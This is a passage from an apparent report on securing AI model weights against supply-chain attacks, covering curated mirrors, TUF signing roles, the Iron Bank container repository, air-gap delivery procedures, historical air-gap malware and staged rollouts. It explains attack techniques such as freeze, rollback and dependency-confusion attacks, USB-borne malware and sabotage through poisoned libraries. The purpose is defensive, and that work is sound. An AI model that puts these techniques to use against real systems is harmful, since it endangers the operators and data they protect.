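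That limit should run on equipment from a different vendor. NVIDIA sells network cards and switches as well as accelerators, so an attacker who controlled its firmware signing could put malicious firmware on both the accelerators that read the weights and the network equipment that carries them. With a separate vendor at the cluster's edge, the attacker would have to compromise two companies.

### Source escrow and inspection since 2025

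In source escrow, a vendor deposits its code with a third party, which releases it if, for example, the vendor goes bankrupt. Microsoft and Amazon announced similar arrangements for European customers in 2025. Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if it had to suspend its services. Amazon planned to give the EU-based staff of its European Sovereign Cloud independent access to a copy of the source code needed to keep that service running.

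Both arrangements protect customers against losing a service, for example because of a political dispute. Neither lets an ordinary customer inspect an update before installing it. Under an escrow contract, a developer would need the right to test-compile each deposit and compare it with the release. Otherwise, it might discover in an emergency that the deposited source is incomplete.

SAFE, a firmware review programme, is closer to the British model. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, started it in 2023. A vendor shows its source code to an approved security company, which publishes a short report identifying the reviewed firmware by its digest. Many customers can rely on the same review and check that they have installed that exact file. The digest is useful only if the reviewers have confirmed that the source code they read produces that file.

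## Offline mirrors and curated repositories

The developer uses pinning, review and rebuilding to decide which files to accept. Those decisions protect a cluster only if its machines cannot download any other files, so the developer gives them an internal mirror and blocks every other source. How much this helps against a compromised public registry depends on how the mirror gets its contents.

### Caches, frozen copies and curated sets

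A caching proxy starts empty and downloads each package from the public registry when a machine first requests it, then serves its own copy for later requests. Nexus Repository, a commercial product, and devpi, an open-source server for Python packages, can both work this way. They also refresh their lists of available versions, by default once a list is 24 hours old in Nexus and 30 minutes old in devpi. A caching proxy needs a live connection to the registry, so it cannot work behind an air gap.

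A frozen copy holds a registry, or part of it, as it stood on one date. The tool bandersnatch copies PyPI, whose full collection fills tens of terabytes. Another tool, aptly, makes dated snapshots of Debian and Ubuntu packages, so engineers can give the whole cluster the same snapshot and replace it once a month.

A curated repository holds only items that have passed a defined approval process. It is usually much smaller than a full mirror because it contains only the packages engineers have requested and their dependencies.

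| Design | What an attacker who controls the public registry can still do |
|---|---|
| Caching proxy | Give a poisoned release to the first machine that asks for it, and through the cache to every later one; hide fixes |
| Frozen copy | Poison anything in the registry on the day of copying, including packages nobody requested; leave fixes out of the copy |
| Curated repository | Poison a release that someone has requested, and hope that it passes every check; withhold fixes |

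A plain caching proxy gives almost no protection against a new poisoned release, and it may keep serving the file after the registry has removed it. A frozen copy keeps out new malicious releases until the next copying date, but nobody can examine a whole registry, so the copy will contain whatever malware was online the day it was made. Only a curated repository forces an attacker to get past a human reviewer, and it takes the most work. Many developers could sensibly use a cache for ordinary laptops and a curated repository for the cluster that holds the model weights.

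### From request to recall

Suppose an engineer needs a new version of a library that reads training data. The engineer requests one exact version from one named registry, and a tool lists the dependencies that the version would bring in. Each dependency not already in the repository needs its own approval.

A machine outside the cluster then fetches the files and calculates their digests. Comparing these with digests from the same server proves little if an attacker controls that server and can replace both the files and the published digests. An attacker could also send the malicious file to the developer's network addresses and the clean one to everyone else. To guard against this, staff can download the file again through an unrelated network and compare the copies. They also check the publisher's signature or provenance attestation, if there is one.

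Scanners then check for malware and known flaws. Harbor, an open-source registry for container images, can scan each image on arrival and rescan the whole collection on a schedule. Rescanning is necessary because researchers keep finding flaws in software that passed earlier scans. KubeDojo's *Self-Hosted Container Registry* explains that Harbor can also block downloads of images with flaws above a chosen severity. But automatic blocking can disrupt a running cluster. If a critical flaw becomes public overnight, a machine that restarts in the morning may be unable to download the image it was using the day before.

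Guidance from the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, calls for evaluating how trustworthy outside material is, as well as scanning it. In a curated repository, reviewers do this by reading the changes and comparing the package with its source. Meanwhile, the files stay in quarantine, a storage area that no cluster machine can reach, until the waiting period ends. Staff should then repeat the scans and check whether the public registry still offers the same file. If it has disappeared, they should find out why before anyone approves it.

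Promotion copies the approved files from quarantine to the internal repository. It must copy those exact files rather than download them again, because a second download could fetch different contents. Two people should approve the promotion, and the record should include each file's digest. For an isolated cluster, staff then carry the files across the air gap.

Developers also have to stop engineers from bypassing the repository. Platform One's *Pipeline Basics* describes a US military build service that checks each container recipe for images from unauthorised registries.

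Sooner or later, someone will discover that an approved file is malicious. Removing it from the repository stops new installations but does nothing about the existing ones. A recall therefore has several parts:

- Staff block the file by digest, so that nobody can bring it back under another name.
- They search the inventories of all container images for it, because an image may contain a copy.
- They use installation records to find the affected machines, isolate them and replace any credentials the file could have read.
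- They keep one copy away from the repository for investigators.

Repositories should retire old software gradually, so that users have time to move to a newer version. Under the University of Cambridge's *Docker images deprecation policy*, an outdated image stays available for three months before staff remove it. Leaving malware available for that long would be dangerous.

### Iron Bank, the US military's container repository

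Iron Bank is the US Defense Department's repository of hardened container images, which have safer settings and fewer known flaws. Platform One, an Air Force software programme, maintains it. Commercial vendors and open-source contributors supply many of the images.

A contributor registers, fills in a form and receives a source repository for the image. According to Platform One's *Getting Started*, the contributor must supply a build recipe based on an existing Iron Bank image, and the program must run without administrator rights unless there is a good reason. A manifest lists each outside file the build needs and its checksum.

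Platform One's *Understanding the Pipeline* sets out what happens next:

1. The build service downloads the listed files and compares their checksums with the manifest.
2. It builds the image in an environment that blocks direct internet access.
3. Scanners look for known flaws, malware and unsafe settings.
4. The results go into a tracking system, where the contributor explains each finding that cannot be fixed.
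5. Platform One's staff merge the project into its main branch, which starts the build that signs and publishes the image.

The second step has a large exception. Builds of Iron Bank's curated images can still install uncurated packages from PyPI, npm and the Go and Ruby registries through proxies. If a recipe specifies the newest version of a Python package, the build may include a poisoned release published an hour earlier.

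Iron Bank also "does not authorize or approve containers", according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It publishes an assessment, and each military programme decides whether to accept the risk. Iron Bank's *Overview* adds that an image can become available without an inspection or a full review of its findings, unless it belongs to Big Bang, a standard set of tools for military software teams. Updates go out before contributors have explained every finding, and an image that misses the deadlines below gets a "non-compliant" label but stays available, according to Iron Bank's *ABC/ORAs Update*.

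| Severity of the flaw | Time to explain it | Time to fix it or reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 days | 15 days |
| High | 10 days | 35 days |
| Medium | 30 days | 180 days |
| Low | 60 days | 360 days |

These deadlines, from Platform One's *Acceptance Baseline Criteria*, reflect a system designed mainly to remove known flaws quickly. Iron Bank rebuilds images every 24 hours with updated operating system packages and checks for new findings every 12 hours. Contributors must submit each new version no later than the day of its public release, which leaves no room for a waiting period. The main defences against a poisoned release are the checksums and an antivirus scanner, but the checksums cannot help if the release was malicious from the start. Iron Bank does not analyse the programs' source code.

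Platform One's *Verified Publisher Program* is a newer route with even fewer checks. It is open only to invited vendors, who supply finished images that Platform One scans but does not build. One image in the programme's sample configuration is pulled using a mutable tag, "latest".

Recall is also weak, because Iron Bank contributors can archive an image but cannot delete it. Archiving hides the image from the public but lets existing users keep downloading it, since some cannot move to a newer version. This makes sense for old software, but a cluster that holds model weights would need a way to block a malicious image completely. Before March 2025, Iron Bank also stopped scanning a version once a newer tag replaced it. *Re-Scanning Old Image Tags* announced new scans for all images in the latest three Big Bang releases, with others to follow.

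Iron Bank puts its collection at over 1,000 containers, while Anchore's *Iron Bank Case Study* (2026), whose text dates from 2023 or 2024, refers to 1,800 base images. Anchore supplies one of the scanners and maintains a list of more than 12,000 known false alarms for Iron Bank, which is some indication of how much work scanning creates.

Users value the shared maintenance. Cesium (2025), which makes 3D mapping software, chose Iron Bank for its open build process and continual updates. Major Matthew Jordan, Platform One's product chief, says in Federal News Network's *Platform One looks to enhance, build on software factory services* (2024) that a patch to the central repository easily reaches everyone who builds on it.

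The sharpest criticism of Iron Bank came from two employees of Chainguard, a competitor that sells images with few known flaws. In *The State of Hardened Container Images Report*, Meyers and Gilbert (2024) found an average of about 110 known flaws in popular Iron Bank images, including 8 of high or critical severity. They found more in popular public images, which averaged nearly 280 flaws, including over 30 of high or critical severity, although the two samples contained different software. A count of known flaws also doesn't show whether a release has been poisoned. Chainguard has since begun supplying images to Iron Bank and lists PyTorch among them.

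Iron Bank was still active in 2026, with new versions of its tracking system released in January and February. Platform One now calls it a "vetted repository of assessed containers", which is more accurate than "hardened". Other parts of the military are trying to examine code more closely. *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the US Army announced a plan in October to have AI vet vendors' code in an isolated environment before the software enters its network.

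### Freeze and rollback attacks

A mirror can do harm without changing any files. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten popular package managers and found that a malicious mirror could exploit all of them. Cappos and colleagues also used false credentials to obtain official mirror status from all five of the Linux distributions they tried.

*Attacks on Package Managers*, by Cappos and colleagues, describes the freeze attack, which relies on old signatures that are still valid. A distribution signs a list of its current packages, and client machines check the list for updates. Suppose the list from 1 June includes a version of OpenSSL with an undiscovered flaw. On 10 June the distribution releases a fix and signs a new list, but the attacking mirror keeps sending the old one. The old list's signature is genuine, so the client finds no update and keeps the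 vulnerable version.

In a rollback attack, the mirror serves older files than the client has already received. An attacker can use this to bring back a flaw that the client's owner has fixed. A client can detect a rollback if it stores the last version number it accepted. A newly installed machine has no stored version number, so it needs another way to tell that a list is out of date.

A waiting period can look just like a freeze attack from inside the cluster, because in both cases the machines do not receive a fix that has been released. Staff should import news of fixes at once, even while the files remain in quarantine, so that they can tell which fixes they are holding back on purpose and which have failed to arrive.

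### How The Update Framework detects old files

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for secure software updates. It divides signing among four roles, so that stealing one key does not give an attacker control of everything.

| Role | What it signs | Usual place for its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many of them must sign | Offline, divided among several people |
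| Targets | The digest and size of each approved file | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline or on a server |
| Timestamp | The digest of the current snapshot | On a server that signs automatically and often |

Each signed document has a version number and an expiry date. A client starts with a trusted copy of the root document and checks for a newer one. It then downloads the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets list in that order. It accepts a new document only if the required number of keys have signed it and

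new version number ≥ last accepted version number

current time < expiry date

The version rule stops rollbacks and the expiry rule limits freezes. If the timestamp lasts one day, a mirror can hide an update for at most a day before the client reports an error. Signatures can't stop a mirror from refusing to send files, but the client's owner will find out. Finally, the client checks the downloaded file's digest and size against the targets list.

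The separation of roles matters most after a break-in. An intruder who steals the timestamp key from the server can prolong a freeze, but cannot approve a new file without the targets keys. The intruder could also publish a timestamp with a very high version number, so that clients reject all later genuine timestamps as rollbacks. In TUF, this is known as a fast-forward attack. To recover, the root keyholders replace the stolen key, and clients then discard the stored version numbers that depended on it.

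The rules also let an operator deliberately return to older software. If a driver update fails, staff sign a new targets list that names the previous driver and give the list a higher version number. To recall a malicious file, they sign a new list without it. A frozen client would not receive either list, so expiry protects recalls as well as fixes.

Flaws in the client software can undo these protections. Cybersecurity Help lists one in the Go implementation of TUF, which did not check for rollbacks correctly, so an attacker could make clients install older software.

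### Expiry dates on an offline mirror

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls expiry "by far the most controversial part" of TUF, because it requires continual signing to counter a fairly narrow threat. With an offline mirror, a timestamp that lasts one day will expire before a weekly delivery reaches the cluster, and the machines will reject good files. Users of Debian's archive of old snapshots already have this problem and usually turn off the expiry check, which lets the installation proceed but removes the protection against freeze attacks.

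It is better to check the dates twice. Staff verify the publisher's documents outside the air gap, while they are still valid. After approval, they sign a new set for the internal mirror with the developer's own keys and an expiry date that suits the delivery schedule. The longest time that a fix could be missing without any machine reporting an error is then

publisher's expiry + time for checks and transfer + internal expiry

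With one day for the publisher's timestamp, two days for checks and transfer, and ten days for the internal timestamp, the limit is 13 days. Any waiting period is added to this. The calculation holds only if staff renew the internal timestamp after a fresh delivery and at no other time. If a server inside the cluster renews the timestamp automatically every night, the machines will keep accepting it even if deliveries stopped months ago.

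VMware describes a test in which a client's stored timestamp expires before the client next checks for updates. The client must still use that timestamp's version number to detect a rollback, so a cluster that misses a delivery can resume later without accepting anything older than it already had.

Expiry also depends on accurate clocks. An intruder who sets a machine's clock back can make an expired document valid again, so an isolated cluster needs its own protected time source. When a timestamp expires, programs already running keep running, but automated reinstallation of a failed machine may stop, so staff need some slack in the schedule for late deliveries.

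### Internal names on public registries

TUF cannot specify which of two repositories should supply a package, so it does not prevent dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's public package instead of the intended one with the same name. Many mirrors list the developer's private packages together with public ones, and installers then usually choose the highest version number, so an attacker can number the malicious package 99.0. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan reported that he had used dependency confusion to run harmless code inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft, and in 2022 an outsider used it against PyTorch.

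An air gap moves the danger to the machine that fetches packages for the mirror. The simplest defence is to keep private packages in a separate repository and reject any request to import a public package with the same name as a private one. Developers can also give all private packages a common prefix and block that prefix in the proxy. For npm packages, they can register the prefix publicly so nobody else can publish under it.

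### The Windows update server flaw of October 2025

Because a mirror supplies every machine, an intruder who takes it over may not need to attack the machines separately.

Windows Server Update Services (WSUS) is Microsoft's software for running an internal update server. On 14 October 2025, Microsoft released an incomplete fix for a critical flaw in WSUS, then followed it with an emergency update on 23 October. Microsoft's *Out-of-band update to address a vulnerability in Windows Server Update Services (WSUS)* (2025) places the flaw in the reporting web service and notes that Windows servers without the WSUS role were not vulnerable.

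CISA's *Microsoft Releases Out-of-Band Security Update to Mitigate CVE-2025-59287* (2025) warned that an attacker could run any code on a WSUS server with full system privileges, without logging in. The flaw affected every Windows Server edition from 2012 to 2025 that ran WSUS. The Record's *CISA releases warning about Windows Server Update Service bug* gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Actively Exploited WSUS Bug Added to CISA KEV List*, an attacker only had to send a malicious cookie, a small piece of data that the server unpacked without proper checks. On the day of the emergency update, the security company Huntress saw attacks on servers exposed to the internet.

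CISA advised organisations that could not install the update immediately to disable WSUS or block incoming traffic to its two default ports. Either step protects the server but stops other machines from getting updates through it.

An air gap would have kept out the attackers Huntress saw, who came in from the internet. But every machine in an isolated cluster must contact the mirror, so a single compromised machine could have used the same flaw. Signatures would have only partly limited the damage. Windows normally requires an update to carry a trusted signature, but researchers have shown since 2015 that an attacker who controls the update instructions can send PsExec, a genuine Microsoft-signed administration tool, along with commands for it to run. A safe design must therefore sign the installation instructions as well as the files.

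Developers can also make the mirror a plain, read-only file server, which is all that most package managers need. The flaw was in code that processed data from clients, and a plain file server gives an attacker far less to exploit. The approval system and signing keys should be on other machines, so that an intruder on the mirror can withhold files but cannot add any that clients will accept. A separate machine can compare the mirror's contents with the signed list every day. Fixes for the mirror's own operating system should come from media that staff have checked elsewhere, because a compromised mirror could withhold the update that would remove the intruder.

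## Carrying updates across an air gap

An offline mirror goes out of date unless somebody brings it new files, so an air-gapped cluster still has a regular inbound channel. Software updates make up much of what comes through it. Staff bring in packages, container images, drivers, firmware, malware signatures, lists of revoked certificates and data on new vulnerabilities. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), written for operators of industrial equipment, gives firmware updates in isolated networks as an example use of portable media.

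An attacker who cannot reach the cluster over a network can try to get malware onto the media used to deliver updates. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) warns that routine maintenance and patching can compromise an air-gapped network. It says that anyone who passes removable media between two systems has "effectively removed or bridged the air gap". The connection is brief, so it gives an attacker less opportunity than a permanent link would, but such transfers often lack the filtering and detailed records of a permanent gateway.

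Some data also has to leave the cluster. Vendors ask for error logs, researchers want their results, and broken drives go back under warranty. Inbound and outbound transfers carry different risks, so a developer should plan them separately.

### One delivery, step by step

Suppose that staff deliver approved packages to the cluster once a week. A careful procedure, based on advice from NIST and the Australian Signals Directorate, could run as follows:

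1. A connected machine with no email and no other job collects the approved files.
2. Staff record every file's digest in a list, then calculate the digest of the list itself.
3. A second machine scans the files for malware.
4. A third machine writes the files and the list to a blank disc and closes it, so that nobody can add to it later. Alternatively, it sends them through a one-way link.
5. Inside the air gap, a receiving machine outside the cluster recalculates all the digests and compares them with the list.
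6. Two people approve the import, and the receiving machine copies only the listed files to the mirror.
7. The disc stays inside. Staff lock it away in case investigators need it, then shred it.

The digest of the list should travel by a different route from the disc. A SHA-256 digest written in hexadecimal has only 64 characters, so one person can carry it on paper while another carries the disc. If an attacker changes both a file and the list on the disc, the list will no longer match the digest on paper. A digital signature on the list also reveals this tampering if the signing key is on a device that the connected machine cannot control.

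This comparison would have caught Ramsay, a spying tool found in 2020. According to the security company ESET, cited in Schneier's *Ramsay Malware*, some versions attached copies of themselves to every program file on a removable drive, which would have given each altered file the wrong digest. The receiving machine has to make the comparison before anyone opens a file, but some malware runs even earlier, as soon as a machine displays a drive's contents. The receiving machine should therefore run a different operating system from the machine that wrote the disc, never start programs automatically, and return to a clean state after each delivery.

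For the scan in step 3, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends using several antivirus engines, running each program in a sandbox (a confined test environment), and checking any signature or checksum. Scanners should unpack archives first, and staff should block any file they cannot inspect. Developers will find that last rule hard to follow because some vendors encrypt their firmware. AI clusters also need disk images, container archives and firmware bundles, which OPSWAT, a company that sells products for this purpose, lists among the formats that ordinary security tools struggle to inspect.

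The record of each import should state who authorised it, what moved, where, when, how and why. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) calls for staff to check at least part of these records every month, and all of them for secret systems. Unusual patterns may reveal an employee abusing the right to move files.

### Why the media should not come back

A closed write-once disc cannot be used to copy data out of the cluster, because nothing more can be written to it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2026) strongly encourages such discs for this reason. An organisation that uses rewritable media should read them through a hardware write blocker and still erase them after each transfer, in case the blocker fails or an attacker defeats it.

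Erasing flash memory, the kind in USB sticks and solid-state drives, is not fully reliable. These devices spread data across their memory cells to even out wear, so overwriting the whole drive may miss some cells. Under the Australian rules, flash memory that has held secret data stays classified as secret even after erasure. An AI developer could apply the same rule to anything connected to the cluster without write protection. It would then shred failed drives instead of returning them to the manufacturer, at a trivial cost compared with the value of the weights.

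Discs are practical only for fairly small deliveries. With 100-gigabyte discs, a weekly delivery of 500 gigabytes needs five, while a full copy of PyPI would need hundreds. Developers can bring in larger datasets on hard drives that stay inside the air gap permanently, or send them through a one-way link.

### Data diodes and filtering gateways

A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in one direction only. A typical one has a light source on the sending side of an optical fibre and a light detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source, so no software command can make it send anything back.

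Most network software relies on replies, so a diode needs a helper machine at each end. The outer machine accepts a file in the usual way and transmits it without waiting for a reply. It has to send extra error-correcting data or repeat the file, because the inner machine cannot request missing data. The inner machine then checks the digest, and staff inside have to report any failure by another route. At one gigabit per second, 500 gigabytes takes just over an hour to transfer.

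A filtering gateway, which security agencies call a cross domain solution, connects two networks and blocks everything its rules do not explicitly allow. Two-way gateways should have physically separate inbound and outbound paths, often with a diode in each.

| Route | What it lets in | What it lets out |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritable drive that goes back and forth | The intended files, plus anything a compromised machine adds | As much as the drive can hold, on every return trip |
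| Closed write-once disc | The files on the disc when staff closed it | Nothing |
| Inbound data diode | Anything the sending machine transmits | Nothing over that link |
| Two-way filtering gateway | Files that pass the inbound checks | Files that pass the outbound checks, plus any data hidden in them |

Gateways work better for documents than for software. Converting a Word document to PDF can make malicious code in it harmless, but a driver is useful only if it arrives unchanged. A gateway can do little more with an update than scan it, run it in a sandbox and verify its signature, and a poisoned release from a real vendor may pass all three checks.

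An attacker moving data out of the cluster has practically unlimited ways to hide it inside legitimate files. The Australian Signals Directorate concludes that a gateway handling complex files can only slow the leak of hidden data, and cautions that human reviewers are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help. The gateway's own software also needs prompt security fixes, and an attacker could poison those updates too.

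A diode is simpler, but it is still a permanent connection, and the agency warns against installing one as the only control. One arrangement puts a quarantine area between two diodes. Files can wait there for inspection, and nothing can flow back from the inner network.

Britain's NCSC revised its advice in May 2026. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes cross-domain security as a way of managing risk along the data's whole path, rather than a single appliance between two networks. The guidance is meant for organisations that expect targeted attacks from people who can find or buy unknown flaws and combine several of them, which fits a developer with valuable weights. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is retiring its older design patterns for importing and exporting data.

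RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that uses data diodes to protect model weights during inference. Its software is fixed, which should mean fewer deliveries but also makes the design unsuitable for general use. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A research cluster could not keep its software fixed for long because its users constantly want new tools.

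### What a poisoned update can do without a way out

If reviewers have approved a poisoned driver, a diode will deliver it just as reliably as a clean one, and every digest will match.

Blocking outbound paths limits what the attacker can do next. The SolarWinds attackers, for example, relied on reports from their backdoor to choose whom to pursue. They would have received no reports from a cluster with no outbound path. They would have had to plan the whole attack in advance, without seeing the machines, and would not have known whether it worked.

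An attacker who controls a vendor's build service may still be able to send new instructions by putting them in the next release, which staff will also carry across the gap. But without feedback, the attacker would be guessing at what to change.

### Seventeen toolkits and their USB drives

ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 toolkits then known to target air-gapped networks and found that every one was designed for some form of espionage and used USB drives to move data in and out.

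According to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*, ESET's review counted only malware toolkits whose parts worked together to create a hidden offline channel between the isolated network and the attacker. It sorted them into two types. In the first, malware on an internet-connected computer infects a USB drive, an employee carries the drive to an isolated machine, and stolen data comes back on the same drive. In the second, someone working for the attackers handles the drive in person.

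Researchers have also found ways to send data out of isolated computers through screen brightness, power supplies and network cables. The Hacker News reported that nobody had yet seen these methods used in a real attack. A developer should therefore control drives before paying for shielded rooms, although the threat of a state attacker might justify both.

At least three-quarters of the toolkits relied on malicious Windows shortcut files or on AutoRun, a feature that starts a program when someone inserts a drive. ESET recommends disabling USB ports where possible, cleaning drives before use, blocking programs from running directly off a drive, and keeping email off the connected machines that handle drives.

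Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known of the 17. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings. It could spread on USB drives and probably entered the plant through contractors. One of its methods exploited a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, so opening the drive's folder was enough to run the malicious code. Two of its drivers carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from hardware companies.

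The malware also collected information about industrial control projects, but the sabotage did not depend on getting any of it out, because the attackers had already built their knowledge of the plant into the program. A ban on taking media back out of the plant would not have protected the centrifuges. The plant needed to stop the malware on the way in, by refusing outside drives and checking each delivery against a list on a separate machine that did not run Windows.

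### GoldenJackal

The GoldenJackal group spies on governments and diplomats. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) reported the discovery of tools the group had used against isolated systems at a South Asian embassy in Belarus, from August 2019, and at a government organisation in an EU country, from May 2022 to March 2024.

ESET could not determine how the group first got into either organisation. In earlier attacks, according to the security company Kaspersky, it had used malicious documents and tampered software. At the embassy, the malware depended on an employee using the same USB drive in connected and isolated computers:

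1. The drive picked up malware from a connected computer. On the isolated computer, the user probably opened a program disguised as a folder.
2. Back at the connected computer, the malware sent the attackers a description of the isolated one, and they replied with more programs.
3. On the next visit to the isolated computer, those programs ran without anyone opening them.

ESET inferred part of this sequence because it never recovered the component that infected the drives or the one that copied stolen files onto them. For the later attacks, SecurityWeek lists tools that copied files into an encrypted container on a USB drive and tools that sent stolen files out.

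Write-once discs would have stopped the attack at the second step, because the isolated computer could not have written its description to the disc. Checking files against an approved list could have stopped it earlier, because the disguised program would not have been on the list.

### Ruby Jumper

The security company Zscaler found a similar campaign in December 2025 and named it Ruby Jumper. Park (2026) attributes it with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea, in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*. The campaign started with a malicious shortcut file that also opened an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article as a decoy.

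One of the group's tools hid the files on a removable drive and put shortcuts with the same names in their place. Clicking a shortcut on an isolated computer would infect that computer. A second tool used a hidden folder on the drive to carry commands in and stolen data out. Park explains in detail how these tools work but does not identify an isolated network that they entered, so the report is better evidence of what the group can do than of a successful theft.

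In step 5 of the delivery procedure, the receiving machine would have found shortcuts that were not on the list. Write-once media would have stopped data from leaving, but malware already running on the receiving machine could still read commands from each new disc, so the machine that writes the discs has to be clean as well.

### Gaps in the record

All 17 of the toolkits ESET studied attacked Windows, mostly by tricking people who open files on a desktop. A Linux cluster that installs packages from a mirror is not vulnerable to a malicious Windows shortcut. But Linux has also had flaws in the code that reads disks and unpacks archives, and a poisoned package does not need to trick anyone, because the cluster installs packages as part of its normal process.

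The count also leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered. ESET dated one sample of a toolkit called USBStealer to 2005, but the first public description appeared in 2014. Three other toolkits are known only from leaked documents. Activity from most of the toolkits seemed to stop soon after publication, but the attackers may have abandoned them, or out-of-date scanners on isolated machines may have missed newer versions.

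ESET's definition also favours attacks with a channel back to the attacker, so it might exclude a poisoned update that contained all its instructions and never sent anything back. The record is therefore good evidence that people carry malware across air gaps on reused drives, but it provides little information about how often vendor updates have done so.

### What can leave a weight-holding cluster

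The time needed to steal data is its size in bits divided by the capacity of the outbound path. The table is based on a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each, or two terabytes. The smaller copy is what an attacker would have if they could compress the model to a tenth of that size.

| Stolen data | Size | At 1 bit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 32 bytes | 4 minutes | Less than a thousandth of a second |
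| Description of a training method | 100 kilobytes | 9 days | Less than a second |
| Compressed weights | 200 gigabytes | About 51,000 years | 19 days |
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | About 507,000 years | 185 days |

A slow hidden channel can therefore leak a key but not the weights. The draft SL5 standard's limit on outbound data takes advantage of this difference, but it covers only the network. A pocket-sized drive can hold four terabytes, so someone could carry the whole model out of the building on one drive.

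An attacker who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights from somewhere else may need to steal only a 32-byte key to decrypt it. Developers should keep such keys in security hardware that uses them without revealing them, and should give the cluster only the keys it needs.

Training methods are harder to confine than weights because, as RAND points out, they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An attacker may find it easier to steal them from an employee's laptop than from the cluster.

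Sabotage needs no outbound path. A poisoned numerical library could introduce small errors into training, damage saved copies of the model on a chosen date, or alter the model's behaviour in a way that remains after release to customers. The attacker could then observe the altered behaviour as a customer, through an export that the developer had approved.

The developer should limit routine exports to small files in a fixed format, such as a table of test scores, because they leave less room for hidden data than free text or images. For secret systems, the Australian Signals Directorate also requires a trusted person or system to review, authorise and digitally sign each export. A vendor may ask for a copy of the machine's memory to diagnose a faulty driver, and that copy could contain both keys and weights. The developer can instead reproduce the fault on a test machine with a dummy model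 and send the vendor the crash report from that machine.

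## Staged rollouts and vendor updates that customers cannot stage

After an update crosses the air gap and reaches the mirror, engineers still have to install it on working machines. They usually limit the damage from a bad update by using a staged rollout. CISA's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), written with the FBI and Australia's cyber security agency, recommends staged rollouts to software makers and says many of the same steps suit an organisation's own IT staff. Google's *Canarying Releases* justifies them on the grounds that most incidents at Google start when someone releases a new program or configuration.

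### How a staged rollout works

In Google's terms, the machines that get the new version first are the canary, and those still on the old version are the control. Engineers compare the two groups over the same period. If they compared the whole cluster before and after the update, they could mistake a change in workload for an effect of the new software.

A routine driver update for a cluster of 10,000 servers might follow this plan, in which the numbers are only illustrative:

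| Stage | Machines | Minimum observation |
|---|---|---|
| Test machines with dummy weights | 10 | 3 days |
| First group in the cluster | 30 | 2 days |
| Larger group, including every type of hardware | 300 | 3 days |
| The rest | Batches of up to 1,000 | 1 day per batch |

At each stage, engineers move running work off the chosen machines, install the update, restart the machines and run a standard test job. The machines then return to normal work while a monitoring program compares their crashes, errors and speed with those of the control. If the canary does clearly worse, the program halts the rollout and restores the previous version. The whole plan takes about 18 days.

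Google recommends choosing no more than about a dozen measurements, because too many cause false alarms, which staff start to ignore. It also strongly advises testing one update at a time, so that engineers know which one caused a problem. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs over a quiet weekend may miss them.

Reverting to the old version can be difficult. To prevent rollback attacks, some firmware blocks the installation of any version older than the current one, which also blocks legitimate reversions. A machine that crashes during startup may never connect to the network to receive a fix. To prepare for this, engineers can keep both the old and new versions of the operating system on each machine and set it to start the old one after several failed attempts. They should practice reverting on test machines before the rollout begins.

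### What a clean test group proves

Suppose each machine has the same chance p of failing during the observation period, and failures are independent. The chance that none of n machines fails is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a serious complication. The rule is a good approximation when n is above 30.

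| Machines without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow on 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Ten test machines are enough to find a fault that crashes most computers, but they will probably miss one that crashes 1 in 50. If 300 machines take the update without failing, engineers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

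For AI training, even that may not be good enough. If 300 machines run for three days (21,600 machine-hours) without a crash, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of one crash per 7,200 machine-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 machines would have a crash about every 43 minutes. Large training jobs run on many machines in step, so a crash on one can force all of them to restart from the last saved copy. Engineers should keep counting crashes as the rollout grows, because a crash-free run on the first 300 machines does not rule out a crash rate that would make training impractical.

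The bound also covers only the failures that someone would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that when a study finds no harm, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long. A driver that slowly uses up memory might take ten days to crash a machine, and one that makes small arithmetic errors might never crash it. The standard test job should therefore produce a known numerical result that engineers can check.

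A large test group can also miss faults if its machines are all identical. If a driver fails only with one version of a network card's firmware, 300 servers without that version will all pass. CISA recommends considering differences in hardware, firmware and settings as well as the number of devices, so the plan above includes every type of hardware in the larger group.

### Code that waits for the right machine

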